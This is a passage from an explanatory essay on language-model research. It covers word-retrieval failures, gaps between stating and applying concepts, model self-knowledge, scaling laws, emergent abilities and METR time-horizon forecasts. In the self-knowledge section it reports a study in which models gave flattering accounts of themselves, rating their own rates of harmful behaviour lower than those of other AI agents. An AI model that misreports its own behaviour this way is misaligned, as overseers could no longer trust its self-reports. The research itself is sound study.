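People sometimes cannot produce a word they would recognise at once. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for something similar in four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. They gave each model 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions and asked for the words. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts, which happened for 15 to 29 per cent of the English words and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones.

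The models could usually pick the missing word from four options. Excluding unclear cases, they recognised 11 English words for every one they did not. But a model can pass such a test by working out which option fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly fitted, the models chose the wrong word in 29 to 41 per cent of English cases.

Giving the model a hint provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism". When told that the word began with *u*, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 attempts, compared with none when it tried again without the letter. Across all the English failures, the correct first letter raised success from 11.2 per cent on a plain retry to 61.6 per cent, while a wrong letter lowered it to 4.8 per cent. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model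 may be searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter, instead of retrieving one it had already selected. Either way, the word was in the model's vocabulary and linked to its meaning, so the 21 failures did not show that the model lacked it.

The models were poor judges of their own failures. The researchers let them reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and they were about as likely to say this of words they could not recognise as of words they could (an odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 means no difference). How often a model reported this state depended mostly on who had made it. In a wider comparison, Mistral-7B reported it 1,468 times and Gemma-3-27B four times. The confidence ratings the models gave beforehand, from 0 to 100, barely distinguished words they would produce from words they would miss. The probability they gave to the token "Yes" when asked whether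 they would recognise the word was a somewhat better predictor, as was a probe of their internal activity. How often the other five models failed on a word predicted a model's failures better than any probe.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

It is also easy to find older models that can state a rule but fail to follow it. GPT-4o could explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it acknowledged that the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

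They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and whenever they write one. A model that can go wrong in ways people do not can pass the same exam without being able to use the concept.

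Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40 per cent of the time to edit one as required. They misclassified about 27 per cent of examples. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale on which guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1.

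A model that fails to write a rhyme might still have the concept of rhyme but lack another skill the task requires. To test whether models applied concepts consistently, the researchers had each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, did so about 2 per cent of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 made nearly as many classification errors as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's failures were therefore partly due to inconsistency, while DeepSeek-R1 seems to have applied concepts more consistently but in ways that often differed from the experts' labels.

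The researchers supported the claim that people would not fail like this with examples, but did not measure how often people who can define the concepts make the same mistakes. Some labels are also debatable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones.

### What Mary knows and what Mary does

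Suppose Mary picks up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the checkout. A model may correctly say that Mary does not know about the mould, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured such errors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B. One of its four benchmarks, SimpleToM, has 3,441 questions about what a character knows, what the character will do and whether that behaviour is reasonable.

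Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9 per cent of those about behaviour. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The model must have been choosing the wrong answer systematically, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do. An observer who noticed this regularity could predict the model's answers about behaviour better than one who relied on its answers about knowledge.

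Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised the model's score on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Much of the original failure therefore came from not using information the model could supply when asked. Showing the model related questions with their answers also raised its score on behaviour, to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

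Gaps this large appeared only on SimpleToM. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the models scored at most 8.5 points higher at identifying attitudes than at reasoning from beliefs, and on a third, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the applied questions. Questions vary in difficulty for many reasons, so the matched questions in SimpleToM are the fairer comparison. The models are small, and the main scores come from answers without written reasoning.

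In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) used pricing problems to test two models, including a newer one that does reason. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini answered eight questions about two cafés competing for customers who dislike both high prices and long walks, giving 720 answers across different wordings and kinds of instruction. The comparison between stating a principle and applying it uses only three of these questions, or 27 answers per model for each kind of instruction. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

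With no special instructions, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of its 27 answers and carried it out correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 and carried it out correctly in 5. Singh then told the models to state the principles and make predictions before deciding. GPT-5-mini scored 7 on both measures, and Singh concludes that the gap had fully closed. But Singh's own results also show a remaining gap of 14.8 per cent, or four answers. If those four had the right principle and the wrong execution, only three answers got both right, and another four reached the correct result without the right principle. The model also identified the principle less often than before. With so few answers, the study shows that GPT-5-mini sometimes failed to apply a principle it had stated, but not that the instructions fixed this.

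Definitions are common in text, and a model can learn to repeat one without learning to apply it. When a model states a rule correctly, that is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule. The evidence is stronger when the model writes out the relevant rule or fact while working on a particular case, as in the step-by-step addition described earlier.

### Naming a rule that no training example states

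Training can also enable a model to state a regularity that it has seen only in examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between a place identified only by a label, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked what the place was, with no distances in the prompt, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time. They could also answer questions about its country and typical food.

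In another task, GPT-3.5 models learned 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. Each training example gave one input and its output, such as 19 and 6. The models could then write a correct definition, such as "divide by 3 and round down", for most of the simple functions, but they struggled with more complicated ones. They could also work backwards from an output to an input. They did well even on functions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, so they were not merely recalling well-known formulas.

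To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often a model gave the same definition when asked about a different function. They also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing, and it failed to identify the cities. The model therefore seems to have worked out the answer during fine-tuning rather than by recalling examples when asked.

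The ability was unreliable. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks given to both. All the hidden facts could be described briefly in words or code that the models already knew. The results therefore don't show that a model could describe a bag of heuristics, which may have no short description.

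Betley and others (2025) found something similar for a model's own habits. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways without training them to describe the behaviour. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, described its code as insecure. A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), reports that such self-descriptions can be produced with a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights that can push a layer's output in only one direction. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activity, reproduced the full behavioural effect. The representations differed from one kind of behaviour to another, which gives no sign of a general faculty for self-description.

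A model can give these reports without observing itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats identifying the city and describing the trained habits as examples of the same ability, which is inferring a common pattern from observations in the training data. The insecure code is evidence about the assistant that wrote it, just as the distances are evidence about City 50337. The steering result suggests an even simpler possibility, that a change that makes a model take risks might also make it more likely to use words like "bold", whomever it is describing.

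### Do models know themselves better than others do?

A model's account of itself could come from what people have written about AI assistants or about how a task is normally done. The model's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 seems to have come from this source, since it described the method taught in school. An account could also come from evidence of the model's own behaviour, in its training data or in the prompt. Or it could come from access to its internal states that no outsider has, which is what "introspection" usually means.

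Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models have such an advantage. They used nine evaluations of behaviour and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates:

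| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models, each asked about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The bottom row has an advantage because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison checks each model's individual answers against its own behaviour and that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so almost everything in the answers applied to AI assistants generally.

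Evidence of past behaviour also helped, but models had no special ability to interpret their own records. When models were given their own measured results in other situations, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. Given only a description, they estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

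Some of the tests could hardly have detected self-knowledge. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation on the test of ability was specific to a model. On some tasks with tools, most of the reliable variation was specific to a model, but the models saw only the start of a long interaction. Large models described themselves no better than small ones did, though the results are uncertain enough that a modest improvement is possible.

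Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can teach it to predict that behaviour. But when Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four models, the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before training. The training did not improve the models' predictions of other kinds of behaviour.

Other researchers have reported signs of introspection on narrower questions. Binder and others (2025) trained models to predict features of their own answers to single prompts, and these models outperformed other models trained on the same answers. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it detected anything. Models sometimes did, and more capable models did so more often. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that these findings may be compatible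 with theirs because the answer to one prompt depends on activity present while the model processes that prompt, whereas no single computation contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Comparing a model with outsiders who have the same information shows whether it has an advantage, but not where the advantage comes from. To find that out, researchers would have to change the mechanism behind a behaviour without giving the model any evidence of the change. They could take two copies of one model and use steering vectors to make one cautious and the other fond of risk. Because this involves no training examples, neither copy would have a record from which to infer its new habit. The researchers would ask each copy about its attitude to risk before it made any choices, then let it see some of its choices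 and ask again. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the self-description | Before the copies see their choices | After they see them | An outside model shown the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Both copies give the same description | Still the same | Gives the same description too |
| Evidence of behaviour | Both give the same description | Each describes its own habit | Does as well as the copy itself |
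| Access to internal states | Each describes its own habit | Each describes its own habit | Does worse, especially after few choices |

The researchers would also need to ask both copies about other people and other AI systems. If the risk-loving copy called everyone bold, the steering vector would only have changed its choice of words. If it called only itself bold, and that description changed when the researchers reversed the vector, this would be evidence that the copy has access to the state that guides its choices.

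## Why falling training loss does not fix what a model can do

A model's description of itself is a weak guide to its behaviour and no help in predicting a model that does not exist yet. Developers predict what a larger model will be like by measuring a series of smaller ones and extrapolating. This works well for training loss, but much less well for particular abilities, such as long addition or forming questions correctly.

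### The scaling law

As models grow, their loss usually follows a curve of this form:

loss = a × N^(−α) + floor

N is the number of weights. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls, and a sets the size of the part that can fall. The floor is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.

Suppose α is 0.3, and a model with 1 billion weights has a loss of 2.6, of which 1.8 is the floor. Multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the other 0.8, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A model with 10 billion weights should therefore have a loss of 2.2, and one with 100 billion a loss of 2.0. This assumes there is always enough training text. The most common version of the law adds a term of the same shape for the amount of text.

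Jared Kaplan and others showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the law holds for tiny models too. They used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. This required a long search for good training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. No clear curve appeared when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but the predictions were accurate when they tried 256.

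Predictions far beyond the data are less reliable because they depend more on the floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of training runs, and the curves agreed closely near the data but had very different floors. They also compared two versions of the transformer. The version that did worse at the tested sizes would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

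### Ten steps in a row

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not settle what a model can do. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a mistake in any of them spoils the result, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. The penalty in the table is the negative logarithm that the training loss uses:

| Probability of success at each step | Average penalty per step | Success on the whole task |
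|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The penalty falls mostly between the first two rows, where the model still fails nearly nine times out of ten. Most of the improvement in its success rate comes between the last two rows, even though the penalty falls by only 0.1 there.

The loss also averages over every token in the text, and few of those tokens depend on any given ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a long sum, and learning to add cuts a model's loss on those digits from 2 to almost 0. Its average loss falls by about 0.00002. Slightly better prediction of commas could lower the average by the same amount.

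### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and others drew attention to abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then rise well above it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among their examples. Deep Ganguli and others argued the same year that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

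Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could be causing the jumps. A test that accepts only a completely correct answer gives no credit for getting nine steps out of ten right, so scores rise late and steeply, as in the last column of the table above, even when each step improves gradually. When they measured the probability of each token instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

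The reply explains many of the original examples. But people who need a correct sum gain little from an answer with one wrong digit, so the late rise in fully correct answers still matters to them. A smooth metric helps with prediction only if somebody can convert it into the accuracy they care about. By Schaeffer's own count, jumps remained after the change of metric in 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.

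### One recipe, two outcomes

Some of the remaining jumps may depend on chance. Training starts from random weights, and researchers normally train only one model of each size because large models are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

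At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that usually succeeded and one that usually failed. The probability of success mostly rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could still see a sudden jump if a smaller network happened to land in the failing group and a larger one in the successful group.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the largest penalty on any token in the answer, so the metric objection does not explain this result. The change with depth was also abrupt. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, even when they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but highly successful networks appeared as soon as the depth reached three layers.

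They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The penalties on the exam answers also formed separate groups, but the training losses formed a single smooth cluster. Answering in the required format is a modest ability, and resetting a few layers only imitates training from scratch. Still, the result is direct evidence that a smooth spread of losses can hide a sharp difference in what models can do.

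### Tasks that get worse with scale

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In 2023 Ian McKenzie and others described a set of tasks where this happens. In one, the model has to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. A larger model has memorised the saying better, so it is more likely to give the usual ending and fail.

Inverse scaling is not a reliable trend either. In 2023, Jason Wei and others found that performance on some tasks fell as models grew, then rose again in still larger models. Average accuracy over several runs can also fall because fewer runs succeed, even as the successful ones improve. Zhao and colleagues found this on a counting task, within certain ranges of model size.

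*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to find out how common irregular trends are. As the loss fell, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, accuracy got worse, changed direction, jumped late, varied erratically or showed no trend.

That percentage depends partly on how the experiments are set up. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments that shared ten tasks, and three of those tasks had trends that differed noticeably between the two sets. A test of common-sense questions produced a clean curve in one set and an irregular one in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices. On another task, one set showed no trend only because its models' losses were too close together. With better measurement, some of the 28 irregular tasks would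 therefore show regular trends, but a developer cannot tell in advance which ones.

### Smooth loss as a sum of many skills

If some abilities appear suddenly, we need to explain why the loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that models learn discrete skills, called quanta, and that the smooth curve averages over many small jumps.

The arithmetic is simple if a model learns the most useful skills first. Suppose the *k*th most useful skill matters for a share of the text proportional to 1 ÷ k², and lacking any skill costs the same each time the model needs it. After the model has learned K skills, the loss still to be removed is proportional to

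1 ÷ (K+1)² + 1 ÷ (K+2)² + 1 ÷ (K+3)² + …

This sum is roughly 1 ÷ K after K skills: about 0.095 after 10, 0.010 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, the result is the scaling law with α equal to 1. Other patterns of usefulness give other exponents.

Michaud and others doubted how far this applied to language models. They acknowledged that gradual improvement seemed typical and that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler. They also treated the skills as independent, although one skill often builds on another. Liu and colleagues, who studied the order in which models learn skills, add that people often cannot interpret the quanta discovered automatically. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for the number of weights well but usually underestimates the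 one for training steps.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) provide the clearest recent support in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 64 small tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether two particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s differed. The loss on each task collapsed suddenly, but at different times, mostly earlier for the more frequent tasks. The average loss across tasks took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

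The researchers built these tasks as separate units, so it is not very surprising that the network learned them separately. They also studied a small transformer that learned to turn numerals into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". From its training history they extracted 13 candidate units, and a simpler model built from these made the same top prediction as the transformer 84.7 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary text divides into such distinct units, and Minniti and colleagues say that complex skills may develop gradually.

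Smooth scaling does not require discrete skills. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes it partly to interference between features. A language model represents many more features than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference shrinks steadily as the model gets wider. The scaling law's good fit therefore does not favour either account over the other.

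### Forecasting accuracy instead of loss

Several groups have tried to predict accuracy directly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the training histories of other models. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicts accuracy for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy.

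Hu and colleagues gave the usual method an advantage, because they supplied it with the true future loss. It still did worse than a version of their network that saw only past accuracy and no losses at all. The table gives average errors in percentage points for four of the tests:

| Test | S-shaped curve, given the true future loss | Past accuracy only | Past accuracy and average loss | Past accuracy and the probability of each token |
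|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Adding average loss to past accuracy generally did not improve forecasts of a model's later accuracy, while adding individual token probabilities helped a little. Averaging removes information about which tokens a model predicts well, and two models with the same average loss can differ in this. But the study covers only multiple-choice tasks, and forecasting the rest of a training run is easier than predicting a much larger model's performance from small ones.

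These results seem to conflict with *Small-Scale Experiments*, in which Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. They build on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others, and in their own check the two versions of the transformer fell on the same line in a plot of accuracy against loss.

The condition about data removes most of the conflict, because Hu and colleagues' runs used 24 different training datasets. Lourie and colleagues had already shown that the data matter in their 2025 study of downstream tasks. Models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared better at CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on another collection, C4, with the same loss on C4 text. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code instead.

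Even with the data fixed, the argument covers less than it may seem to. The check used tasks on which very small models already score above chance, so it provides little evidence about abilities that appear later. The retrained copies of Qwen suggest that near a threshold, models with similar losses can differ sharply in what they can do. And even if models with equal losses have equal abilities, a developer cannot infer from this what a model will be able to do at a loss nobody has reached yet. Lourie and colleagues accept this, and recommend comparing losses to choose between designs, but not to forecast what the chosen design can do.

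A more modest aim is to estimate the best score a model can achieve with a given amount of computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to draw a curve for each of six tests that 98 per cent of models should fall below. It then checked each curve against models released over the next few months. On four of the six tests, the share of these newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98 per cent.

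That is less impressive than it sounds, because even a poor prediction would land close to the target. Averaged over all six tests, the curves missed it by 2.2 points, while a flat line that left out computation missed by only 3.6. The curve for difficult mathematics also shifted so much that, for models with 13 billion weights, the estimated attainable score rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. Better training methods must account for most of that rise, since the size of the model was the same.

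### Bends beyond the data

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible formula, in which the curve can bend several times and depend on several quantities at once, such as the number of weights and training steps. It gave the best extrapolation on eight of nine language tasks. On one of them, LAMBADA, its predictions of the error rate were typically off by about 1.1 per cent of the true value, against 2.1 per cent for the standard formula. Most of the other formulas tested were simplified versions of it.

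The formula could even predict progress on a logic task where the loss barely moves for the first few hundred training steps. But even perfectly precise measurements do not always reveal a coming bend in the curve. Caballero and colleagues generated artificial results from their own formula, with no noise, then tried to recover the curve from part of them. They could predict what happened after a bend only if some of the points they used lay close enough to the bend. A curve with a distant bend fits the earlier points almost as well as a curve without one, just as quus agrees with plus on all the numbers someone has added so far.

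Researchers may be able to get around this by making the task easier, so that small models reach the point where scores start to rise. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution along with each problem. Without hints, the Delphi family of models scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Given half the words of each solution, models trained with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7 per cent.

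Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of computation, and the two could largely substitute for each other. The researchers therefore fitted one S-shaped curve to both:

accuracy ≈ S(β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of the computation, H is the amount of help, and S rises from a low level to a high one. The full formula also has adjustable upper and lower limits. After fitting it to small models given various amounts of help, the researchers set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

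Researchers used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the accuracy of one trained with a thousand times more. With hints, their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true figure of 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. The hints in this case came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. Across several model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

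This is strong evidence that an ability can be predictable even when small models score zero on the usual test. But the main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so they do not show how often the method would predict a breakthrough that never happens. The method also requires a test with worked solutions or a stronger model, and someone has to think of the ability before testing for it.

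### When a procedure replaces remembered cases

An ability could jump while the average loss hardly moves, for example if a model goes from remembering cases to using a general procedure. Suppose a model has good heuristics for short sums and then learns a procedure for sums of any length. Its predictions improve mainly on long sums, which are rare in ordinary text, so the loss barely changes. But its accuracy on a test of long sums could rise from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent.

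Experiments on small networks have shown that training performance does not always determine which rule a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the training questions. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule correctly produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the second produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

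Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size on data in which the other sentences mostly favoured the correct rule. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent on sentences that separate the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero. The larger networks behaved more like rule-followers, but chance decided which rule they followed. The scores show which rule fits each network's answers, but the researchers did not look for a rule inside the networks that guided those answers.

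Grokking shows that a single network can change its method during training. The network that learned addition modulo 113 had already memorised its training sums when its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, and in this case researchers did find the rule that guided its answers. But its average loss on all possible sums also fell sharply, because it learned only sums. A language model has to predict so much else that the same change would barely affect its average loss.

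The closest evidence from models trained on ordinary text concerns much simpler abilities. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, the model should give 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but every run at the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared at a different time in each run, and the probability of the right answer rose sharply from one saved copy of the model to the next.

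Baherwani and colleagues also found part of the cause. They took the attention patterns from the version of the model just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it. These patterns determine which positions a model draws information from. Changing 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. They had chosen the heads with the largest effects, but the result shows that a change inside the model produced the jump. Two of the heads had learned to look at the previous token and to copy from the earlier sequence, which together could work as a general procedure for repetition. The researchers mostly used a single prompt for each task, so they did not establish how general the procedure was.

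Jumps in large models' more complex abilities may come from rules replacing remembered cases, but this is still a conjecture, and the best-studied example gives it little support. Nikankin and colleagues tracked how Pythia-6.9B learned arithmetic and found that its heuristics built up gradually and no general procedure replaced them. To test the idea on a newer model, researchers would need copies saved throughout its training and problems unlike those in its data, such as sums of unusual length. If accuracy on those problems jumped, they could examine the internals of the copies saved just before and after the jump to see whether the mechanism had changed.

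## Why trends over time do not settle future abilities

Forecasters cannot determine from training loss what a model will be able to do, but they can instead measure ability directly in successive models and extend the trend. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour.

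### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

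ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so

time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

For example, if α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of about 26 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

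The latest figures come from METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### A year beyond 27 hours

Suppose the horizon was exactly 1 hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later. Many curves pass through both points. An S-curve, for instance, grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, and there is one for every ceiling above 27 hours. The table shows what several curves give for November 2027:

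| Curve | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Straight line (1.3 hours more each month) | 43 hours |
| Exponential through both points (doubling every 4.2 months) | 195 hours |
| Exponential from 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 30 hours | 30 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 76 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 169 hours |

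These calculations are only illustrative, because METR changed its tasks between the two dates. The first set had about 170 tasks, and the one METR introduced in January 2026 had 228. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the 228-task set. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks.

METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released between the two dates, in August 2025. For that month, the straight line gives 7.5 hours, the exponential 2.3 hours and the S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling 2.4 hours. The estimate counts heavily against the straight line, but it does not distinguish between the other two curves, whose forecasts for 2027 differ by more than 100 hours.

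METR fits an exponential curve, which matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that a ceiling that was still some way off could not be detected from the data.

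### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

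The comparison of errors is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes counts far more than being wrong by a factor of ten about a horizon of a few seconds. The S-curve therefore had to fit the newest models closely, but not the oldest.

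Its forecast also implied a ceiling on the horizon, which is much more specific than predicting that growth will slow. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes two months after that point, so a curve that stays close to the data must level off below about four and a half hours. Scott Alexander writes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the next model released exceeded the curve.

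Ge and colleagues' second model treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning in writing. When the first levels off, the second can keep ability growing, so a series of separate technologies can look like one exponential. They estimated turning points of November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. This model's forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. Kinniment and colleagues' figures from November show no flattening, but a few months is a short test. The underlying claim is that growth will stop without another breakthrough. This is harder to test, because anyone can call whatever kept growth going a breakthrough.

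Ge and colleagues said they were only showing that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not offering a rigorous forecast. Their curve failed, but that does not refute their claim about fragility, and a separate reanalysis from the same month supports it.

### Four curves that fit equally well

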